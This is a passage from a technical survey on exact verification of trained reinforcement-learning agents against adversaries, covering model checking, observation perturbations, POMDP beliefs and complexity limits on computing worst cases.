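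In the tool's largest tests, an agent on a square grid had to avoid two obstacles. *COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026), a later paper on the same tool, applied it to an agent that schedules repairs for three bridges over 20 years. The agent let a bridge fail with probability 3.55%, although a perfect agent could have avoided failure entirely.

| Model | States in the full game | States with the agent frozen | Time to build and check |
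|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 8,576 | 252 | 5 seconds |
| Three bridges | 156,579 | 27,856 | 51 seconds |
| Obstacles, 10×10 grid | 1,077,628 | 1,000,000 | 56 minutes |
| Obstacles, 11×11 grid | 1,885,813 | 1,771,561 | 70 minutes |
| Obstacles, 12×12 grid | 3,148,444 | 2,985,984 | Check failed |

The obstacle tests ran on a laptop with 8 GB of memory, and building the models took most of the time. Freezing the agent removed few states from the 10×10 grid but cut the number of transitions from 119 million to 29 million. Storm ran out of memory on the full game but could solve the smaller model.

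The model shrinks less when there is an adversary, because it has to keep all of the adversary's actions. Gross (2025), in *Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking*, avoids this by freezing all the players. In a simplified Pokémon battle starting near the end, one trained agent wins 34% of the time and the other 66%. These figures have no sampling error, but they describe only this pairing. Even with both players frozen, model checking a full battle had not finished after 24 hours.

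If an agent chooses its actions at random, assuming that it always takes the most probable one can give a very wrong result. In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Gross and Spieker (2024) tested an agent that climbs a wall while avoiding falling objects. Its probability of ever being hit was 0 under this assumption but 1 when they used its real action probabilities. An agent that makes a fatal move with some small fixed probability at every step will eventually make it. The accurate model had 40,960 states instead of 8,192 and took 22 minutes instead of two and a half.

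### Agents with a finite memory

Suppose that the network-defending agent from the earlier example follows a rota instead of choosing at random. It watches the gateway for four steps, installs updates on the fifth and starts again, so it still watches 80% of the time. If the adversary may wait in $s_0$, it can wait for the fifth step and then rush the unwatched gateway, which always succeeds. The true worst-case failure probability is therefore 1, but a tester who used the 80% figure would again compute 0.25.

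The agent's choice depends on a counter with five settings, so the counter has to be part of the state. Each of the two states where play continues, $s_0$ and $s_1$, becomes five states, one per setting. In general, an agent with $m$ memory settings multiplies the number of states by up to $m$.

Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the transition formula for such agents. Let $n$ be the memory setting and $z$ what the agent observes in state $s$. The agent takes action $a$ with probability $\delta(a \mid n,z)$ and changes its memory to $n'$ with probability $\eta(n' \mid n,z)$. With an adversary action $b$ added, the formula becomes

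$$P_\pi(s',n' \mid s,n,b) = \eta(n' \mid n,z) \sum_a \delta(a \mid n,z)\, P(s' \mid s,a,b)$$

The linear programs work as before, with pairs $(s,n)$ in place of states, provided the adversary sees the memory setting. An adversary that cannot see it faces a harder kind of problem.

Even a little memory can make a model too large to check. Remembering one yes-or-no flag could double the 11×11 obstacle model to about 3.5 million states, more than the 12×12 model that COOL-MC failed to check. Remembering the last three observations, with 20 possible values each, could multiply the number of states by up to 8,000.

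### Recurrent networks

Agents that need memory usually use recurrent networks. A recurrent network's memory is a list of real numbers that is updated after every observation. This memory can take infinitely many values, so its product with the game's states is infinite.

On a real computer the memory has finitely many settings, but there can be too many to enumerate. A list of 64 32-bit numbers has $2^{2048}$. A time limit also makes the number of reachable settings finite, but each sequence of observations can lead to a different one, and with ten possible observations and 20 steps there are $10^{20}$ sequences. Hudák and colleagues note that researchers therefore usually estimate the value of such an agent by simulation.

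One alternative is to put a lower and an upper limit on each number in the agent's memory, forming a box that contains every memory state that could arise. If the agent behaves safely everywhere in the box, it is safe. If it doesn't, the result may be a false alarm, because the box can also contain states that never arise. For example, if two of the numbers always have opposite signs, the box can still contain points where both are positive, and the agent may behave badly only there. Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the errors from including such extra states accumulate over many steps.

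Marzari and Marchesini instead estimate the share of possible memory values that lead to a bad action for a given observation. They prove that computing this share exactly is #P-hard, which makes it at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. Their method collects memory values from the agent's own play, trains a classifier to recognise realistic ones and samples from those. The estimate has a margin of error and a confidence level. It measures how common the bad cases are, but an adversary may be able to steer the agent into a rare one.

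Another option is to replace the network. Hudák and colleagues train a recurrent network, extract a controller with finitely many memory settings that imitates it, and compute the controller's exact value in Storm. *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (2020) divides the network's memory into a limited number of settings and can increase that number if the resulting controller fails the check. In both cases, an operator can rely on the guarantee only by deploying the controller, because the original network may behave differently in exactly the situations that an adversary would look for.

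### Agents that keep learning

If the agent keeps learning, the tested policy soon goes out of date. In principle, the tester could treat the network's weights as part of the agent's memory, since the learning algorithm is a fixed rule for updating them. But a network can have millions of weights, and the adversary can influence the updates through its play.

Certificates do tolerate some changes. Take the certificate from the network example, $V(s_0)=0.25$ and $V(s_1)=0.5$, and let $w$ be the probability that the agent watches the gateway. The two inequalities for $s_0$ then become

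$$0.25 \ge 1-w \quad\text{and}\quad 0.25 \ge 0.5\,(1 - 0.625\,w)$$

Both hold whenever $w$ is at least 0.8. The inequalities for $s_1$ hold as long as the agent isolates the compromised machine at least half the time. The proof considers one step at a time, so it still holds if the probabilities change during play but stay within these limits.

A developer could enforce the limits by overriding the network whenever its output falls outside them. Without this safeguard, the tester has to query the network again in every reachable state after each update. The network uses the same weights for all states, so learning from one state can change the agent's behaviour in others.

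### Agents that search before each move

Many game-playing programs use a trained network only as a guide and search through possible continuations before each move. To get such a program's action probabilities, the tester has to run the search in every state. At one second per search, running it once in each of the 27,856 states of a model the size of the bridge example would take almost eight hours on one processor. If the search uses random numbers, one run per state isn't enough. Estimating a probability near 50% to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes about 9,600 runs, and doing so in every state would take more than eight years.

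*Monte Carlo Continual Resolving for Online Strategy Computation in Imperfect Information Games* (2018) faced this problem when measuring the exploitability of a search program. Running the search separately in every situation that the player can distinguish took too much computation, even in the study's small games. The paper instead ran it once for each group of situations that share the same public information. This required switching off a feature that focused the search on the player's actual situation, so the paper measured a slightly different program.

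To combine several runs of a randomised search, they averaged the policies and then computed the exploitability of the result, rather than computing each policy's exploitability and averaging those values. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose that each run returns a single move, and that rock, paper and scissors come up equally often. Each run's policy has an exploitability of 1, but the averaged policy has an exploitability of 0. The lower value is correct if the program runs a new search before every round, with random numbers that the adversary cannot predict. If the program searches once and reuses the answer, an adversary that discovers the move can win every round.

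The search budget is part of the agent. A program that examines 1,000 continuations may choose differently from one that examines 2,000, and a guarantee for one doesn't carry over to the other. If the budget is set in seconds, the agent's behaviour also depends on the speed of the processor, so a tester should fix the number of continuations instead. A program that keeps its search results from one move to the next also has memory.

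A guarantee for the network alone does not apply once a developer adds search. In games with hidden information, search can introduce weaknesses. *Look-ahead Search on Top of Policy Networks in Imperfect Information Games* (2023) describes a player searching for a hidden ship. If the search assumes all the remaining positions are possible, an opponent can exploit this by never placing the ship in some of them.

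### Adversaries that alter what the agent observes

Some adversaries change what the agent observes instead of making moves in the game. For example, an adversary might shift the position that a car reads from its GPS, so that the car's controller acts as if the car were somewhere else.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, call this model a state-adversarial MDP. In each true state $s$, the adversary chooses a false state $\hat s$ from a permitted set $B(s)$. The agent then acts as it would in $\hat s$, but the game continues from $s$. Once the agent is frozen, the adversary's problem is an ordinary MDP whose actions are the false states:

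$$P_\pi(s' \mid s,\hat s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat s)\, P(s' \mid s,a), \qquad \hat s \in B(s)$$

This is the same kind of average as before, except that the adversary chooses which of the agent's responses to trigger, so value iteration and linear programming still work.

An example from the paper has three states, and in each the agent can stay or move on to the next. It gets a reward of 1 for moving on from the first state or for staying in the second or third, and nothing otherwise. With a discount factor of 0.99 and no adversary, the best agent gets 1 at every step, for a total value of 100. An adversary that can show this agent any state reduces its value to 0. When the agent is in the first state, the adversary shows it the second, so it stays. When the agent is in the second or third, the adversary shows it the first, so it moves on. An agent that ignores its observations and flips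 a coin has a value of 50 with or without the adversary.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that such a game may have no memoryless agent that does best from every starting state.

The adversary's MDP is finite if the game has finitely many states and each set $B(s)$ is finite. This holds when all readings are whole numbers and the adversary can change them by a limited amount. If it can raise or lower each of ten readings by 1, or leave it unchanged, it has $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ options in each state. For an agent that never randomises, the tester can group these options by the action they trigger, which leaves at most one option for each of the agent's actions.

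*Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies via Model Checking* (Gross, Simão and colleagues, 2022) computed exact worst cases this way for alterations to a single reading. It compared them with two attacks that use the gradient of the network's loss to choose the alteration. One attack changed the same reading, and the other could change every reading. The table gives the increase in the probability of a bad outcome.

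| Altered reading | Bad outcome | Exact worst case | Gradient attack on the same reading | Gradient attack on all readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi's fuel level | Running out of fuel with a passenger on board | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Selling price of a stock | Bankruptcy | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Non-renewable power supply | Blackout | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.98 |

An adversary that changes the taxi agent's fuel reading by at most 2 can make it fail every time, but a tester who relied on the gradient attacks would have judged the agent fairly safe. The exact calculation took 25 seconds. In the last row, the attack on all readings did more damage than the exact worst case for one reading, so a guarantee has to specify which alterations it covers.

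If the readings can take any real value within a range, the adversary has infinitely many options. The problem may still be manageable if the game has finitely many true states and the agent never randomises. The tester then needs to know only which actions the adversary can trigger in each state. If the tester includes an action that the adversary can't trigger, the guarantee is looser but still valid.

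For a robot whose true state consists of positions and speeds, the set of states is infinite too, and the tester can no longer list them. Zhang and colleagues do prove a bound on the damage that doesn't require solving the adversary's MDP. The agent's loss is at most

$$2\left[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] R_{\max}\, D$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward in absolute value and $D$ is the most that an alteration can shift the probability of any set of actions. For $\gamma = 0.99$ and $R_{\max} = 1$, the bound is 19,802 times $D$. An agent with a value of 100 can't lose more than that if rewards are never negative, so the bound is informative only when $D$ is below about half a percentage point.

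Researchers therefore often train an adversary instead. This adversary is a neural network, so it only approximates the best response, as Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) acknowledge in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*. Their trained adversary made simulated walking robots walk backwards, whereas earlier attacks had made them stop. The earlier results had thus understated the possible damage. The new results may understate it too, so Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, test each agent against many trained attackers. The 2021 paper also found that agents with recurrent memory can withstand these attacks better, so memory may make an agent safer while making an exact check infeasible.

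### Errors and omissions in the model

Every exact result depends on the model's transition probabilities. Gross urges caution in interpreting the 3.55% failure probability for the bridges because it comes from invented deterioration rates. The model also assumes that inspectors always rate a bridge's condition correctly, although in practice their ratings of the same component can differ by several points.

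The model has to match the deployed system even in small details. If the bridge agent chooses repairs that exceed its budget, the simulator replaces them with the first permitted option on a list, so the result applies to the network together with this rule. COOL-MC can also check an agent in a different model from the one it trained in. It does not require the two models to agree, so users have to establish that themselves.

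One way to allow for errors is to let the adversary choose the uncertain probabilities. *Adversarial Robustness Verification and Attack Synthesis in Stochastic Systems* (2021) accordingly defines a frozen agent's robustness as a guarantee that holds for every model in a given set. In the network example, a probe succeeds 37.5% of the time when the agent is watching. If the true figure could be as high as 40%, a probe could succeed up to 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 = 52% of the time overall, and the worst-case failure probability would rise from 0.25 to 0.26. A looser guarantee tolerates larger errors. The values $V(s_0)=0.3$ and $V(s_1)=0.5$ remain valid for any true figure up to 50%.

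*Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (Kraske, Ho and colleagues, 2026) computes how much sensor error an agent with finite memory can tolerate while still meeting a required level of performance. Allowing more error never raises the worst-case value, so the limit can be found by bisection. If the error can vary over time, the calculation takes polynomial time, and the error only needs to depend on the agent's memory state, not the whole history. If the error is unknown but constant, the algorithm can take exponential time. The limit for varying error is also safe in this case, because it covers constant errors too.

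These methods allow for wrong probabilities but not for missing actions. Suppose the adversary in the network example can also log in with a stolen password, which makes the agent fail 60% of the time. Including this action in the model would add the inequality $V(s_0) \ge 0.6$. If the tester doesn't think to include it, the certificate for 25% still passes every check. The certificate is a correct proof about the modelled game, but the deployed agent can fail more than twice as often.

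## What goes wrong when the adversary sees only part of the situation?

An adversary that cannot see the whole state has to act on what it believes about the state, so the worst case depends on those beliefs. There are usually infinitely many possible beliefs, so a finite set of inequalities with one value per state no longer gives the exact worst case.

The network-defending agent's rota leaves the gateway unwatched on every fifth step, the update step, so an adversary that sees the agent's step counter can always succeed by rushing then. If the rota instead starts at a random point and the adversary sees only whether it has a foothold, the adversary learns nothing by waiting. A failed rush or probe also ends the game, so the adversary's plan is a fixed sequence of actions. A plan that ends in a rush works only if the rush falls on the update step, which has a probability of at most 0.2.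 A plan that ends in a strike first needs a successful probe, which has a probability of 0.5, and the strike then works half of the time. The agent's worst-case failure probability is therefore 0.25 instead of 1.

The adversary may know the agent's program by heart. It is missing only the starting point of the rota.

### Beliefs take the place of states

The adversary now faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the decision-maker receives signals about the state instead of the state itself. Let $T(o,s' \mid s,a,b)$ be the probability that the game moves to state $s'$ and shows the adversary signal $o$ when the agent takes action $a$ and the adversary takes action $b$. Freezing the agent still allows the tester to average over its choices:

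$$T_\pi(o,s' \mid s,b) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, T(o,s' \mid s,a,b)$$

As before, $s$ has to include the agent's memory. If the adversary sees the agent's action, that action is part of the signal.

The adversary's belief $\beta$ gives the probability of each state in the light of everything it has seen and done. Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs*, state the standard rule for updating it. After action $b$ and signal $o$, the new belief is

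$$\beta_{b,o}(s') = \frac{\sum_s \beta(s)\, T_\pi(o,s' \mid s,b)}{\sum_{s''}\sum_s \beta(s)\, T_\pi(o,s'' \mid s,b)}$$

The numerator is the probability of receiving the signal and ending up in $s'$, and the denominator is the probability of receiving the signal at all.

In the rota example, the adversary starts by assigning probability 0.2 to each counter setting. A probe always works on the update step and works 37.5% of the time on the others, so it works 50% of the time overall. If it works, the probability that it fell on the update step rises to 0.2 × 1 / 0.5 = 0.4.

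A belief contains everything in the past that matters for the future, so the adversary's problem is again an ordinary MDP, with beliefs as its states. The earlier proofs, which consider one step at a time, still apply, but the states can't all be listed. After a successful probe, the adversary can return to $s_0$, wait three steps and probe again at the same point in the rota. A second success raises the probability that it has found the update step to 0.64, and a third raises it to 0.83. The probability never reaches 1 and never repeats, so even two states and five counter settings produce infinitely many beliefs.

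A time limit makes the number of beliefs finite, though it can still grow exponentially with the number of steps. Fijalkow and colleagues mention one class of games where the number is finite even without a time limit. In these games, moves and signals involve no chance, so only the starting state is uncertain. There may still be exponentially many beliefs.

### Agents that draw a policy in secret

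The same difficulty arises in games where both players see everything, if the agent hides which policy it is playing. Some training methods produce several policies with a probability for each. Fictitious play repeatedly computes a best response to the average of the opponent's past policies and returns the average of these responses. Double oracle keeps a list of policies for each player, computes how often players limited to these lists should use each policy, and then adds best responses to the lists. A simple way to play the result is to draw one policy at the start and keep it until the end, without showing the adversary which one was drawn.

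In rock-paper-scissors, such an agent is as predictable as the search program that reuses one result in every round. The adversary breaks even on average in the first round, sees the move and wins every later round, so on average it wins $n-1$ of the $n$ available points. Averaging the policies would hide this weakness, because one draw fixes all the agent's decisions, and each decision the adversary sees helps it predict the rest.

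The hidden part of the state is the drawn policy $k$, which never changes. Let $P_k$ be the transition probabilities when the agent uses policy $k$. If the game moves from visible state $x$ to $x'$ after adversary action $b$, the update simplifies to

$$\beta'(k) = \frac{\beta(k)\, P_k(x' \mid x,b)}{\sum_j \beta(j)\, P_j(x' \mid x,b)}$$

*MOMDPs* (Chadès, Carwardine and colleagues, 2012) gives this formula for a conservation problem. Managers can see the condition of a Gouldian finch population, but they don't know which of four experts' models correctly predicts how it will respond to their actions. The paper calls this a hidden-model MDP.

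The calculation can be much faster when there are few hidden possibilities. In one version of the finch problem, with 81 visible conditions and two models, planning four steps ahead took 704 seconds with a general POMDP algorithm and 0.6 seconds with one that treated only the model as hidden. In another version, with two visible conditions and four models, planning five steps ahead took 349 seconds with the general algorithm and 107 seconds with the other.

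In the worst case, though, a hidden model is as hard to deal with as any other hidden state. Chadès and colleagues prove this with a puzzle in which a player must find out which of several possibilities is true by asking a limited number of questions. Each answer is random but consistent with the truth. An adversary can face the same puzzle against a frozen agent. Its actions are the questions, each policy in the draw gives answers consistent with a different possibility, and the adversary wins by naming the right policy.

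Removing the secret can make the adversary's problem much larger. Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* that, in a game with a fixed number of steps, any random draw among policies is equivalent to a single policy that randomises at each step. For example, the rock-paper-scissors agent could choose at random in the first round and then repeat its last move. An adversary that saw the last move would face an ordinary MDP with a handful of states. In general, however, the equivalent policy depends on the entire history, so each history may need its own state.

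### Games with a fixed number of steps

Suppose a tester has tables of the transition probabilities, signals and payoffs, and the number of steps is not much larger than the size of the tables. The tester wants to know whether the adversary can reach a given expected total payoff. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis prove in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* that this problem is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains NP, and most computer scientists believe that its hardest problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, though nobody has proved it.

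If the adversary is blind, meaning that it receives no signals, the problem is NP-complete. To see why, consider a logical formula with 50 yes-or-no variables and 200 clauses. Each clause names values for three of the variables and is true if at least one of them has its named value. Chance secretly picks one clause. The adversary then chooses a value for each variable in turn, and it wins if the clause is true. The state needs to record only the clause and the next variable, so about 10,000 states are enough. But the adversary doesn't know the clause, so it can be certain of winning only if its values make all 200 clauses true. Deciding whether such values exist is a classic NP-complete problem.

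Signals can make the problem even harder. Suppose chance sets some of the variables during play and shows the adversary their values. The adversary then needs a good reply to every possible outcome, and deciding whether it has one for each is PSPACE-complete.

Bovy and colleagues show that the problem is still NP-hard when a player sees the whole state with probability ½ at each step and nothing otherwise. The state might stay hidden throughout, so a player that wants to be certain of winning still needs a plan for that case. If the player also receives partial signals, the problem is PSPACE-hard.

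Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis add that, most likely, no efficient program can even play an optimal policy in real time, however long it had to prepare. This may reassure an operator somewhat, because real adversaries also have limited computing power. But it doesn't guarantee safety, because the result concerns perfect play in the hardest games, and an adversary may do nearly as much damage with a simple policy.

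### Games without a time limit

If the game can go on forever, no algorithm can always determine the worst case. Madani, Hanks and Condon proved this by reducing a known undecidable problem to the problem of finding the worst that a blind adversary can do.

Let $M_b$ be the matrix of transition probabilities $P_\pi(s' \mid s,b)$ for adversary action $b$. Let $\beta_0$ be the starting distribution and $f$ a vector with a 1 for each failure state and a 0 for every other state. A blind adversary has nothing to react to, so its plan is a sequence of actions $b_1,\dots,b_m$. The probability that the agent is in a failure state when the adversary stops is

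$$\beta_0^{\mathsf T} M_{b_1} M_{b_2} \cdots M_{b_m} f$$

Deciding whether some sequence makes this product exceed a threshold $\lambda$ is the emptiness problem for probabilistic automata, machines that read a sequence of symbols and move at random between finitely many states. *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton* (Rote, 2024) shows that the problem is undecidable even for automata with seven states.

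His proof starts from the Post correspondence problem, a puzzle about pairs of words. With the pairs (a, ab) and (ba, a), for example, using the first pair and then the second spells "aba" on both sides. No algorithm can decide for every list of pairs whether some sequence makes the two sides match. Rote gives each pair a matrix, chosen so that multiplying the matrices joins the words. He encodes the joined words as strings of digits $v$ and $w$ and reads them as the decimals $0.v$ and $0.w$. If $|v|$ is the number of digits in $v$, the quantity

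$$\frac{10^{-2|v|}}{99} - (0.v - 0.w)^2$$

is positive if the words match and negative if they don't. Further steps turn the matrices into transition probabilities, so that the adversary can exceed the threshold exactly when the puzzle has a solution. An algorithm for the adversary's problem would therefore solve every such puzzle, which is impossible.

For long words this quantity is only slightly above zero, but settling for an approximate answer doesn't make the problem solvable. Fijalkow and colleagues explain that no algorithm can distinguish games where the adversary's best chance of reaching its target is above 2/3 from games where it is below 1/3, which follows from earlier work by Condon and Lipton.

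This also means that no type of computer-checkable certificate can prove a bound of 2/3 for every agent whose true worst-case failure probability is below 1/3. If one could, a program could search through all possible certificates while a second program searched for attacks by computing the adversary's best plan for one step, then two, and so on. The second program eventually finds an attack that succeeds with probability above 1/3 if one exists. One of the two searches would therefore always finish when the worst-case failure probability was above 2/3 or below 1/3, and the result would show which case held, which no algorithm can do for every game.

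The outlook depends on what the adversary is trying to achieve:

| The adversary's aim | Can an algorithm always decide whether it can exceed a threshold? | Can an algorithm approximate its best result? |
|---|---|---|
| A high total over a fixed number of steps | Yes (PSPACE-complete) | Yes |
| A high discounted total | No | Yes |
| Keeping the agent from its goal forever | No | Yes |
| Making the agent fail eventually | No | No |
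| A high long-run average | No | No |

Discounting helps because late payoffs hardly count. If no single payoff exceeds $R_{\max}$ in absolute value, everything after the first $n$ steps adds at most $\gamma^n R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $R_{\max} = 1$, this is below 0.1 after 688 steps, so a tester can solve the 688-step game and add 0.1 to the adversary's result to get an upper bound. The exact question is undecidable only because the true value may equal the threshold, which no approximation can confirm. Otherwise, a close enough approximation shows which is larger. An operator can avoid this problem by accepting a slightly looser bound, though solving 688 steps may take far too long. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (2026) proves that approximation also works in a class of partially observed games, and that a program can always confirm that a discounted value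 is strictly above a threshold.

An adversary that only needs to keep the agent from its goal is also easier to bound. The adversary's chance of blocking the agent forever is at most its chance of blocking the agent for $n$ steps, which a program can compute. Bertrand, Bouyer and colleagues (2020) prove in *Decisiveness for countable MDPs and insights for NPLCSs and POMDPs* that an algorithm can approximate the blocking probability to any precision, using upper and lower bounds. If the adversary instead wants to cause a failure, its chance of doing so within $n$ steps gives only a lower bound on its chance of ever doing so.

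No such approximation exists for long-run averages. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) shows that even an approximate answer for a blind player would reveal whether a given program halts, which is undecidable.

Designers can avoid undecidability by imposing a deadline, which puts the problem in the first row of the table. Restricting the adversary's memory also works, but the resulting guarantee doesn't cover adversaries that remember more, and the calculation may still be hard. *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs* (Vlassis, Littman and Barber, 2012) shows that it is NP-hard to find the best strategy for a player that sees and remembers nothing and draws its action from the same probability distribution at every step. The problem becomes easy if the player must repeat a single action, because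 a tester can then try each action in turn.

Randomising can help an adversary that forgets, although it gains nothing against a frozen agent when the adversary sees the state. Suppose a door opens after someone presses a red button and then a green one, and the adversary can't remember which it has pressed. If it always presses the same button, the door never opens, but if it flips a coin each time to choose a button, the door eventually opens.

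### Several adversaries with separate observations

An attack may involve several adversaries that want the same outcome but see different things, such as intruders on separate machines who cannot contact each other. Each must act without knowing what the others have seen.

Bernstein, Givan and colleagues prove in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that finding the best joint plan is NEXP-complete for two or more such players when the number of steps is smaller than the number of states. NEXP contains the problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that a computer can check in exponential time. Unlike the PSPACE result, this result rules out a polynomial-time algorithm without any unproven assumption, because NEXP is known to be larger than P. It holds even if the players' combined observations would reveal the whole state.

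The proof uses a board that the players must cover with tiles so that neighbouring tiles match. Each player learns the location of one square and must name the tile that belongs there. Neither player knows the other's square, and the squares may be the same or adjacent, so the players can be sure their answers will be consistent only if they agreed on a valid tiling of the entire board beforehand. A location takes few digits to write down, but the board can have exponentially many squares.

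A tester can get a simpler bound by assuming that the adversaries share all their observations immediately. They then act as one adversary facing a POMDP, or an MDP if their combined observations reveal the state. They can do at least as well as adversaries that don't share, because each can ignore what the others tell it.

### Why best responses in poker are easier to compute

Poker players can't see each other's cards, yet a program can compute an exact best response to a frozen poker agent in time proportional to the size of the game tree. This is consistent with the PSPACE result because the two results measure the size of the game differently.

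A game tree has a separate node for every possible sequence of events. The program first weights each path by multiplying the probabilities of the chance events and the agent's actions along it. It then works backwards from the end of the game. At each of the adversary's information states (everything the adversary has observed and done so far), the program adds up the weighted results of each action over all the hands the agent might hold, and keeps the best action. Because the adversary remembers its earlier moves, its later information states branch like a tree, so the program can choose the best action at each one separately. The sequence form, a compact way to write down policies in such games, relies on the same property. The program needs to visit each node only a fixed number of times.

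The hardness results apply to a state graph, which merges all the histories that lead to the same state. Unfolding such a graph into a tree can make it exponentially larger, as Bovy and colleagues point out for models with several possible environments. In the game with 200 clauses, the graph has about 10,000 states, but the adversary has $2^{50}$ sequences of choices. An algorithm that takes linear time on the tree therefore takes time exponential in the size of the graph.

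In poker, merging histories would save less, because a good agent's bets depend on the earlier betting. The rules also keep each hand fairly short. A secret draw among $k$ policies is easy to handle in this form, because it adds one chance event at the start, which makes the tree at most about $k$ times as large.

### An upper bound from an adversary that sees everything

If the tree is too large and the POMDP too hard, a tester can assume that the adversary sees the whole state. Finding the best response then means solving an ordinary MDP, which a linear program does in polynomial time. The agent's failure probability against this adversary is an upper bound for every adversary that sees less, because a fully informed adversary can ignore the extra information.

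The bound can be very loose. Suppose an agent hides at random in one of 10 places and the adversary has one guess. A fully informed adversary knows the place and always finds the agent, so the bound on the adversary's chance of success is 1, but the true chance is 0.1. With 1,000 places, the bound is still 1 and the true chance is 0.001.

The difference comes from the order of averaging and maximising. If $Q(s,b)$ is the probability that the agent fails after action $b$ in state $s$ when the adversary is fully informed from then on, then

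$$\max_b \sum_s \beta(s)\,Q(s,b) \;\le\; \sum_s \beta(s)\,\max_b Q(s,b)$$

On the left side, the adversary has to choose one action for all states, while on the right side it can choose a different action for each. In the hiding game, the left side is 0.1 and the right side is 1.

A different model of the same game sometimes gives a tighter bound. Nothing happens between the agent's choice of a hiding place and the adversary's guess, so the tester can model the two as simultaneous. The place is then no longer part of the state, and the MDP gives the correct answer of 0.1. If the adversary has several guesses, the state can record how many places the adversary has ruled out. The first guess finds the agent with probability 1/10, the second with probability 1/9 if the first missed, and so on, so the probability of finding the agent within three guesses is 3/10. A tester can postpone a random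 draw in the model until it first affects something, as long as the probabilities still account for everything the adversary has seen.

Another option is to assume that the adversary learns each state one step late. Fijalkow and colleagues mention this interpretation of the fast informed bound, a standard upper bound for POMDPs. In the hiding game with one immediate guess, the bound is 0.1. If the adversary may wait a step before guessing, it learns the hiding place first and the bound returns to 1. If the agent moves to a new random place at every step, the bound stays at 0.1, because knowing the previous place doesn't help the adversary guess the current one.

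### Narrowing the gap from both sides

POMDP solvers improve on these bounds by working with beliefs directly. They compute both a lower and an upper bound on the adversary's best result.

Any specific plan gives a lower bound. The plan has a fixed success probability in each starting state, so its success probability for a belief is a weighted average of those probabilities. The solver keeps a collection of plans and uses the best one for each belief. For a fixed number of steps, a large enough collection gives the exact answer, but that collection may contain exponentially many plans. The finch problem with two visible conditions and four models needed 3,753 plans to look only five steps ahead.

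For the upper bound, solvers can use the fact that information never hurts the adversary. Suppose a belief is an even mixture of two others. If the adversary learned which of the two was correct, it would do at least as well as before, so its value at the mixed belief is at most the average of its values at the other two. Upper bounds at a few beliefs therefore give an upper bound at every mixture of them.

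In a hiding game with two places and one guess, an adversary that knows the hiding place always wins, so the first upper bound is 1 for every belief. Once the solver finds that the value is 0.5 when both places are equally likely, the bound for other beliefs falls too. A belief of 75% and 25% is an even mixture of the 50–50 belief and certainty about the first place, so its bound is (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75. This bound is exact, because an adversary that guesses the likelier place wins 75% of the time.

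Heuristic search value iteration (HSVI) maintains both kinds of bound, and when payoffs are discounted, it is guaranteed to make the gap between them as small as the user wants. Without discounting, the model checkers PRISM and Storm compute valid bounds on the probability of reaching a failure state, either by replacing the beliefs with a finite grid or by cutting off exploration. An operator can rely on the upper bound whenever the program stops. However, Fijalkow and colleagues caution that these bounds may never meet, and that no algorithm can make them meet for every POMDP.

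They prove that an algorithm can close the gap when the current state, the action and the next signal together always determine the next state. An agent that secretly draws one of several policies meets this condition if the adversary sees the rest of the state, because the drawn policy never changes. An algorithm can therefore approximate such an agent's worst-case failure probability to any precision, even in a game without a time limit.

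## How large a game can be checked exactly?

Computing a frozen agent's worst case against a fully informed adversary takes time polynomial in the number of states, but the number of states can be enormous. Developers usually describe a game with variables instead of listing its states, and each new yes-or-no variable doubles the number of states, a problem researchers call state explosion. A network of 30 machines, each either clean or compromised, has $2^{30}$ states, or about a billion. Storing one 8-byte value per state takes about 9 gigabytes for 30 machines, 9 terabytes for 40, and 9 million terabytes for 60.

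### Games described by variables

*The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* (Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 1998) compares two ways to describe a game. A flat description lists every state and every transition probability. A compact description gives each action one small decision tree per variable, which sets the probability that the variable will be true after the action. In the paper's example, a player builds a sand castle. Two variables record whether there is a moat and whether there is a castle, so there are four states. An attempt to build the castle succeeds with probability 1/2 if there is a moat and 1/4 if there isn't. A third variable would add only one tree per action but double the number of states to eight.

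Suppose a tester wants to know whether a player who sees the whole state can reach a goal with at least a given probability. The tester can find out in polynomial time if the game has a flat description, but with a compact one the problem is EXP-complete, as Littman and colleagues report from their earlier work. It is then among the hardest problems solvable in exponential time and provably has no polynomial-time algorithm. If the description is compact but the player may take only a polynomial number of actions, the problem is PSPACE-complete, like the problem of a partly informed adversary in a game with a fixed number of steps.

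Freezing the agent doesn't remove this difficulty, because in some games the agent's actions have no effect and the adversary faces exactly the planning problem above. Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues (2000), in *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems*, similarly conclude that for games that end after a finite time and have a compact enough description, no algorithm can always compute an optimal policy in time polynomial in the description's length.

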